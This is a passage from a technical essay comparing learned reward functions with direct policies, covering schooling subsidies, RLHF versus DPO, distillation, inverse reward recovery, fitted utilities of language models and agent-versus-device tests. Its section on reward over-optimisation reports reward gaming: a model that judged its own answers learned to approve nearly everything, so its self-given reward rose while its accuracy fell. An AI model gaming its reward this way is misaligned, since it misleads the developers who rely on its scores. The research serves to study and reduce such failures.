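Predicting the effect of subsidies from wages also requires a strong assumption, that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from any other source. Parents might instead see the subsidy as a sign that school is important, or feel obliged to spend it on their children. In other estimates based on the PROGRESA trial, the grant increased enrolment much more than an equal reduction in children's wages would have. If that is right, a model that learns only from wages should predict too small an effect, unless other errors offset this.

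A large programme can also change wages. If many children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining child workers more, which would make school less attractive. A model of a single family's decisions takes wages as given, so the wage change has to be estimated separately.

If families in different villages want similar things, wage differences between the villages help researchers infer a family's utility function, much as observing the family in a second environment would. Researchers still have to assume how parents value the future and what they expect from it.

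### Data, structure and changed circumstances

The three cases differ in how much the new decisions resembled the old ones:

| | Chess | Routes | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New decisions | New positions, same rules | New trips, often with new combinations of start and destination | A subsidy absent from the data |
| Source of the objective | Known: win the game | Learned from trips | Learned from family decisions |
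| Explicit objective compared with | The same policy without search | A hand-tuned objective | A randomised trial |
| Result | Small gains for most players, larger ones for the strongest | 16 to 24% more exact matches | Predictions tracked the trial |

Only the chess studies compared an explicit objective with a policy on the same data. Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia without changing the network or its training games, so the additional accuracy must have come from planning. The gain was small because the network had already learned, from millions of recorded games, most of what players usually do. The gain in Carlson's experiment was larger, but it didn't come from planning alone, because the engine also supplied chess knowledge that Maia-3 didn't have.

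For routes, the advantage of a reward function comes mainly from its structure, which lets every trip along a road provide information about that road, wherever the driver was going. A policy network would have to learn this structure from examples unless the designer built it in. For instance, the network could predict a driver's next turn from the lengths of the best routes after each turn, but this policy would contain a planner to find those routes.

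The school subsidy provides the best evidence that an explicit objective can help when circumstances change, but much of the benefit may come from assuming that subsidies and wages are interchangeable. In the simplified example, a policy fitted to income and wages could make the same prediction if the researcher entered an income of 1,100 pesos and a wage of 200. A policy with a separate input for the subsidy couldn't make that prediction, because the input was always zero in the data.

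A fairer comparison would use the same trips, map and travel times for both methods. One program would learn a reward function, and the other a policy network that takes the destination as an input. Researchers could then compare the programs' predictions on ordinary days and after a bridge closes, giving both the updated map.

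## Experiments on language models trained from human preferences

With language models, researchers can use the same human judgements to fit either a reward function or a policy, so they can compare the two approaches in a way the route data don't allow. A language model is a policy. The situation is a prompt $x$ plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a model can imitate example answers, developers usually improve it further by having people read two answers to the same prompt and pick a preferred answer $y^+$ over a rejected answer $y^-$.

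### Two routes from the same comparisons

Both common methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the choice depend on the difference:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, for example, its reward is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

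The two-stage route is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model by maximising the sum of $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over all comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score for a complete answer. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

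where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ determines how strongly the new policy has to stay close to it. The best policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

But $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ answers of 53 tokens, so the developer has to search for a good policy by sampling.

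Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this search. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer can fit the policy directly by maximising

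$$\sum_i \log \sigma\!\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\Big)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward model and no sampling.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and people prefer the first 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two-stage route gives a reward difference of $\ln 4$, which makes the first answer $e^{\ln 4/0.5} = 16$ times as likely as the second. DPO fits the ratio of the two probabilities directly, so that 0.5 times its logarithm equals $\ln 4$, and this ratio is also 16. Both routes give the first answer a probability of 94%.

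*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that this agreement holds generally if the reward models and the policies represent the same set of reward functions. Both routes then minimise the same loss over the same set, so they find the same scores, and exact reinforcement learning turns those scores into the policy that DPO finds. The theorem resembles the equivalence between cloning and IRL for demonstrations. It holds for any number of comparisons but assumes exact optimisation, a unique best fit and a policy class that contains the solution.

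### The summarisation experiment

In practice, the two-stage route often does better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues made the two routes as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. Each model first learned from about 117,000 example summaries. The reward model and the DPO policy then started from the same trained model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

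The second stage also used DPO, so a difference in optimiser couldn't explain the result. For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison for DPO. The policy wrote all its summaries in a single batch before this training began. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts, and Swamy and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

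The two-stage route clearly beat DPO, with a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every number of human comparisons tested. A second pass of DPO over the human data didn't close the gap, but the reward model could still improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. The two-stage policy also scored better on the training objective, so its advantage didn't come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

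This improvement took extra computing. The policy has to write 25 summaries for each of 93,000 prompts, about 2.3 million in total, and the reward model has to score them all, whereas DPO doesn't need any of these summaries.

### Explanations that fell short

The result is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before settling on a sixth.

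The first explanation is that feedback on a policy's own answers is especially useful. They object that the labels on these answers come from a reward model trained on the old data, so the answers add no new information. The second explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. But both methods used the same penalty in these experiments, and earlier work found that adding a further penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

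A third explanation is that redundant examples make the problem computationally easier to solve, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training data for the second stage by generating summaries for additional prompts, but the win rate barely changed. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, because the first batch could have already provided all the computational benefit.

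Reward models might also make better use of varied data, but the reward model could still improve the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single policy and GPT-4o chose the winners.

The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, but also that reward models predicted human choices better on new comparisons of the familiar kind. A model that had to build its score from token probabilities did worse, and the score implied by DPO did worse still. Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the difference on familiar ones.

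### A simple scorer and a complicated writer

Their remaining hypothesis is that a good scorer is simpler than a good writer and therefore easier to learn, much as a single goal in the grid is easier to learn than a table of moves.

A token's probability in the best policy depends on how good the finished answer is likely to be if that token is chosen. DPO therefore has to learn something close to action values, while the reward model only has to score the finished answer.

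The reward model and the policy use almost the same network, so both have about the same number of candidate functions. Swamy and colleagues suppose that training favours simple functions within a large network. If so, reward learning finds a simple reward function, and policy training then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. DPO could do equally well if it were restricted to those policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this without first learning the reward function.

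One test of the hypothesis used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement. This suggests a small network is enough to score summaries. But people disagree about summaries, and noise in their choices could also explain why the larger reward model did not clearly do better.

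Two further tests removed the difference in difficulty between scoring and writing. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which left hardly any continuation to predict, and the two-stage route's advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A perfect scorer must contain the information in the human summary, and copying that summary gives a perfect answer. The second stage brought no improvement, even though the policy hadn't reached its limit, since another pass of DPO helped slightly.

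The hypothesis predicted both results, which is good evidence for it, but each test also changed other things that could explain its result. GPT-4o wrote and judged the two-word summaries, and there are far fewer good two-word summaries to choose from than longer ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the human summary for a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

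The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data, and they think summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had.

The experiment compared the routes on one task, with short answers, one family of fairly small models and a single batch of samples. It is enough to refute the claim that a reward model can never help when it learns from the same comparisons as the policy, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for long conversations or computer programs. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, but this experiment did not test that.

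### Scoring without being able to write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute one version of this explanation. Every policy defines an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Some researchers had suggested that such a model scores answers poorly because it also has to learn to write good ones.

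Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still rarely write a correct answer. For every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 100 and the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy can rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 10 million attempts.

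One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. These are NP-hard to find but easy to check. Researchers trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect cycles. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it couldn't write a single correct cycle.

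Razin and colleagues think implicit reward models usually do worse because they depend too much on the exact tokens. Training that raises the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it. In experiments with six language models, ordinary reward models did better on paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit ones did as well or better.

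This might also explain why two tests removed the gap. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so attention to particular tokens should do less harm in both cases. A test could separate the explanations by varying how hard it is to write a good answer while keeping the amount of possible paraphrase the same.

The cycle experiment doesn't show that DPO produces a good policy, since a policy that never writes a correct cycle is useless for the task. A reward model wouldn't help much either if all 25 cycles it could choose from were incorrect.

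### Coverage, misspecification and amount of data

Other studies trace the gap to the available comparisons or the choice of models. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with RLHF that used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO did better in all their tests, which covered dialogue and programming. They attribute DPO's weakness to comparisons that cover too few of the possible answers.

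Their smallest example has three answers and one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO can fit this comparison perfectly with any policy that never gives the second answer, including one that gives the third answer 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning can't produce that policy if the reference policy gives the third answer a probability of zero, because the penalty for departing from the reference would be infinite.

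But real language models give every answer some probability. Suppose the third answer has a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model rates it just 1.5 points above the first answer, the same bad policy becomes optimal for the two-stage route. In practice, sampling may protect that route, because the answers it learns from would almost never include the third.

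In a larger simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the comparisons didn't include it. The reward model made similar errors on missing answers, but the penalty kept PPO from following those errors.

The amount of data matters too. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and the effect of the penalty itself, the loss is about

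$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \ \text{ for RLHF} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \ \text{ for DPO}$$

When the reward and the policy each have 100 features and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF and DPO have equal loss at 10,000 comparisons. RLHF does better with fewer comparisons, and DPO does better with more. If the developer chooses the best $\beta$ for each amount of data, DPO's loss becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two methods' losses differ only because of the number of features. Nika and colleagues expect the reward to need fewer features than the policy mainly in tasks with many connected steps.

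Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens with unlimited data when one of the model classes is too limited:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both routes find it | DPO does as well or better |
| **Policy class is misspecified** | RLHF does as well or better | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

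If no available policy is ideal, RLHF can still learn the true reward and pick the best policy available, while DPO picks the policy that best fits the comparisons. If the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the wrong scores, an error that DPO avoids. Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a language model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing scorer as the true reward and weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing parts of the network. The results matched the predictions, although the tests used a version of DPO that learns from fresh samples. In the tests with a strong reward model, RLHF was given the true reward and did not have to learn it.

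By this account, the two methods in the summarisation experiment would have performed equally well with unlimited data, since their model classes nearly matched. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied limited data, using two-token answers. The true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the best policy must also account for the second token, which can involve all $d$. The squared error in the learned scores is then of order $d/n$ for DPO and $(k \log d)/n$ for a reward model. This result makes precise the idea that learning to score answers is easier than learning to write them. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

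The advantage depends on finding the relevant features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. For a method that avoids this search, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$. With a million comparisons, roughly where their lower bound for DPO begins to apply, that bound is about eight times DPO's error. This method may do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that a reward model can keep the advantage without the search.

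All these methods also share the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can fail when several people judge the answers. If three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no reward function can reproduce all three majorities.

### Errors that optimisation exploits

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained to maximise its scores will favour answers that the model overrates. This is called reward over-optimisation. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 25 answers has an average score of 2.8, but half of that is error, so its true quality averages 1.4.

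In this example, quality still improves with more samples, but by less than the scores do. Quality can get worse if the errors are larger for unusual answers and optimisation favours those answers. Under the formula for the best policy, an answer whose reward is too high by 0.5 becomes $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times too likely relative to the others. An error of that size would turn an even choice between two answers into 62 to 38. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Swamy and colleagues used for DPO, the factor is about 22,000. DPO has the same weakness because its policy contains an implicit reward, although it does not search separately for high-scoring answers.

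Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, measured an extreme case, in which one language model both wrote the answers and judged them. They tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. After 400 training steps, the model's accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had risen because it had learned to approve nearly everything. With a separate, fixed reward model, the policy can't change how answers are scored, so it can gain undeserved reward only by producing answers that the reward model already overrates.

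Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to train the judge on labelled examples and by penalising it for approving everything.

### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid learned rewards when a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. The reward function is then a short program, so the remaining difficulty is finding answers that pass.

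Many requests are only partly checkable. For these, Dash and colleagues have a language model split the prompt into a checklist and a separate judge decide whether the answer satisfies each item. The reward is the share of items satisfied. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these conditions earns 2/3. Averaging also reduces the effect of the judge's random errors. With eight items and independent errors, the variance of the reward is at most 1/32, compared with up to 1/4 for a single yes-or-no judgement. The disadvantage is that incomplete answers earn some reward. Training on such checklists raised accuracy on IFEval by up to 11.1 percentage points.

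With automatic checkers, reinforcement learning can become very similar to behavioural cloning. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, propose treating every stage of training as likelihood maximisation. Learning from general text and from example answers already has this form. For reinforcement learning, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, which is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all correct answers. The gradient of its logarithm is

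$$\nabla \log p(x) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

This is the update for cloning the model's own correct answers, weighted by how often it writes them. The reward function only determines which answers the model copies. Those answers change as the model improves, so training doesn't maximise the likelihood of a fixed dataset.

Standard reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 also copies correct answers, but it weights each prompt in proportion to $p(x)$, so it learns little from difficult prompts. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of 0.01. With 16 attempts per prompt, the method Song and colleagues use gives it an average weight of about 0.15, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

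Because every stage now uses the same loss, a developer can mix general text, worked examples and the model's own correct answers instead of using them one after another. In a controlled test on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing gave higher accuracy than separate stages for the same total computing. But the model's own answers are useful only if some are correct. Razin and colleagues' model never wrote a correct answer on the Hamiltonian cycles, so there would be no correct answers to train on unless the mixture included cycles from another source.

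## Learning from the behaviour of AI systems

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a planner. For example, a stronger language model is often the easiest source of correct answers for training a weaker one. In its simplest form, distillation is behavioural cloning with a program as the expert, and the program can produce as many demonstrations as the developer can pay for. Researchers sometimes know the reward that the expert learned from, so they can check a reward function inferred from the expert's behaviour against the true one.

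### Copying answers or earning rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The teacher for distillation was R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The distilled model and the one trained by reinforcement learning both started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

One student learned from about 800,000 example answers, going through them two or three times. About 600,000 of these were solutions to reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other student learned by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science, for over 10,000 training steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved at the first attempt:

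| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Each step of reinforcement learning used 512 answers, so the second student generated over 5 million answers during training, while the distilled student generated none. But DeepSeek first had to train the teacher, which took 147,000 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. Creating the example answers took only 5,000 of those hours. These figures exclude training the base model that R1 started from.

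The result fits Du and colleagues' theorem that discovering good behaviour from rewards can take far more data than copying an expert. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve how models with 7 and 16 billion parameters performed on AIME problems, and their answers became longer but also more repetitive. However, the two students learned from different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, and a student that only copies it is unlikely to do much better. DeepSeek expects that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students substantially.

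A student model may need far fewer examples than DeepSeek used. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trains the same base model on R1's answers to 920 past AIME problems.

### Marking the student's own answers

A student that learns only from the teacher's answers may not know how to continue after a mistake that the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation deals with this much as DAgger does, by letting the student write the answer and asking the teacher about each step. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise

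$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the part of the answer that the student has written so far. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. It only has to give its probabilities for the next token.

These probabilities contain much more information than a reward for the finished answer. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student learns from its reward that "21" is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. With on-policy distillation, a 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 comparisons with the teacher.

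*Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, an article in the trade publication Maginative, gives secondhand figures of 1,800 GPU hours for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning on a mathematics task. That is a tenfold reduction, although the headline claims 30x. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the two methods need almost the same computation per update, because the teacher replaces the reference model used in reinforcement learning. Any large reduction must therefore come from fewer updates or shorter answers.

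Later papers question how much the teacher and the fresh samples contribute. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that answers collected from the student in advance often work better than fresh ones, and suggests choosing between them by how much the student's and teacher's predictions overlap at the start. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes most of the gains to making the student's unlikely tokens less likely, which doesn't require a teacher. A method that does only this raised a small model's score on AIME 2024 by 35 points, 17 more than on-policy distillation.

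Learning from a well-informed teacher can even reduce a model's accuracy. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn from copies of themselves that were shown extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Across five models that reason at length before answering, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% of its previous value.

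### Recovering a known reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to work back from a language model's outputs to its training reward. They built a reward function that gives toxic text a low score and used it to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then paired non-toxic outputs, representing the trained model, with toxic ones, representing the model before training. The inferred reward had the form

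$$\hat{R}(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$$

where $h(o)$ is a list of numbers by which the network represents the text $o$ internally. The algorithm looked for weights $w$ that gave the non-toxic text in each pair the higher score, with an extra penalty when the toxic text scored higher.

The researchers tested the inferred reward functions on 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's function classified 84% correctly and the larger model's 89%, slightly better than the original reward function. These percentages measure agreement with the labels, not with the original reward. In a simpler demonstration, where the model completed sentences with one adjective, the rank correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.40 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

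Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. This table shows how often the models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model is a weaker test, since the original training had hardly changed its behaviour. Yet the larger model yielded the more accurate classifier, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from sorting the examples into toxic and non-toxic text rather than from what the model had learned. An auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained to do couldn't sort its outputs this way. As with human demonstrations, reward functions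 that fit about equally well gave different scores.

A researcher with the token probabilities from before and after training can instead compute the implicit reward that DPO relies on. This score would rank answers exactly as the true reward does if training reached its optimum. Real training stops short of that, so the score also reflects incidental effects of training.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model is first trained by reinforcement learning. A larger student model then generates its own answers and learns from how that training changed the small model's probabilities for the tokens in them. This signal can be useful even when the small model is worse than the student. The developer thus gets something close to a reward function from two policies, the small model before and after reinforcement learning, without fitting a separate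 reward model.

### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

Nobody writes down a reward function for most of the preferences a language model expresses. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a utility function can still summarise them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

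Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ a utility that varies randomly around a mean $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. A language model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

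A table of choice probabilities would need 124,750 numbers, one for each pair of the 500 outcomes, while the utility model needs only 1,000. The utility model can predict the choices well only if they are largely consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that its accuracy on new pairs rose steadily with the scale of the language model. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The values that larger models gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

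An important objection is that a model's choices may depend on the wording of the question. Averaging over both orders of the options can hide this. Suppose a model always chooses $x$ when $x$ comes first and chooses $y$ 90% of the time when $y$ comes first. The average is 55% for $x$, so the utility model records a slight preference for $x$, although the order determined nearly every answer. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were more consistent across versions of the same comparison, which partly answers the objection. But swapping the options tests only one change of wording, and a different question about the same outcomes might produce a different ranking.

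Stated choices may also differ from what a model does in other settings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The fitted function therefore helps predict choices outside the original format, but it would be a poor substitute for the policy itself. It also covers only the 500 listed outcomes. Extending it to new ones requires another model, such as the simple linear predictors that Mazeika and colleagues trained on the networks' internal states. In larger models, these predictors were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

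### Agent or device

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that a system pursues the fitted utility. A falling stone always moves towards the ground, but gravity explains this without any goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose comparing the two kinds of explanation by Bayes' rule. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent is a system described by the function it optimises. With $g$ for possible goals, $d$ for possible mappings and $h$ for the observed behaviour, the comparison takes the form

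$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid h)}{P(\text{device} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})} \times \frac{\sum_g P(g)\,P(h \mid g)}{\sum_d P(d)\,P(h \mid d)}$$

Orseau and colleagues apply their method to an object moving in a small grid world. Suppose instead that an object moves in the larger grid of 10,000 cells, where walls leave only one route between any two cells, and that it heads for the same cell from several starting points. If the object is an agent whose goal is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 cells, the observed moves have a probability of at least 1/10,000. If it is a device whose move for each cell was chosen independently at random, its moves in $N$ different cells have a probability of $1/4^N$.

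With equal prior probabilities, the odds in favour of an agent are therefore at least $4^N/10{,}000$. They exceed 1 once we have seen moves in seven cells, and after 20 cells they are over 100 million to one. The threshold is seven because a goal takes about 14 bits to describe and each entry in the move table takes 2.

The result depends on which devices we consider. Suppose an object in an open grid rolls right along its row until it reaches the outer wall, then stays there. One of four simple devices, "always move right", predicts this perfectly, so the devices give the behaviour a probability of 1/4. Only one goal in 10,000 fits, so the device explanation is 2,500 times as likely. Likewise, we should compare a utility function fitted to a language model's choices with mechanical rules, such as "choose the option with more positive words", and not only with random choice.

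*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a continuous measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is based on how much better soft-optimal policies for a given utility function are than uniform guessing at predicting a system's actions. A robot that always takes the one correct move out of four scores close to 2 bits per move for the right goal, while a robot that moves at random scores 0. Researchers can also apply the measure to a class of utility functions by searching for the one that predicts best.

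MacDermott and colleagues define utility over variables such as the cells of the grid, and leave out the system's own actions, to exclude utility functions that merely restate the policy.

### The model inside a general policy

These methods treat the policy and the goal as alternative descriptions of the same behaviour. Besides the goal, a planner needs a model of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent acting from a policy needs one too if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

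In the basic setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input, and its probability of success must be close to the highest possible for every goal in a large class, including goals with many successive steps. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate the environment's transition probabilities, and the estimates improve as the agent masters longer goals.

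The maze shows how this works when the result of each move is certain. If the robot's goal is a neighbouring cell, it moves straight there unless a wall separates the two cells, so its first move reveals whether there is a wall. Checking all 19,800 borders this way recovers the whole map from the tables of moves for all 10,000 goals, which take 200 million bits.

Probabilities require more complicated goals. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip on a patch of floor. We give the robot the goal "either press the left button and then slip at most $r$ times in 100 crossings, or press the right button and then slip more than $r$ times". A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. If it switches from right to left when $r$ reaches 20, the probability of slipping is about 20%.

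*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't observe the full state. The theorem applies to agents that accept many different goals, so a policy for a single goal, such as the thermostat's, can still be much simpler than a model of its environment.

Those agents still need to represent the environment when they learn a policy. But the theorem concerns the information in the policy, not how the policy computes its actions. The robot with 10,000 tables never searches for a route, although its tables determine the map. A designer who wants to plan with the model must first extract it, and Richens and colleagues say that more scalable extraction methods are still needed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead trains a language model directly to predict how an environment will respond. Its developers use it both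 as a separate simulator for an agent and as part of a single model that predicts and acts.
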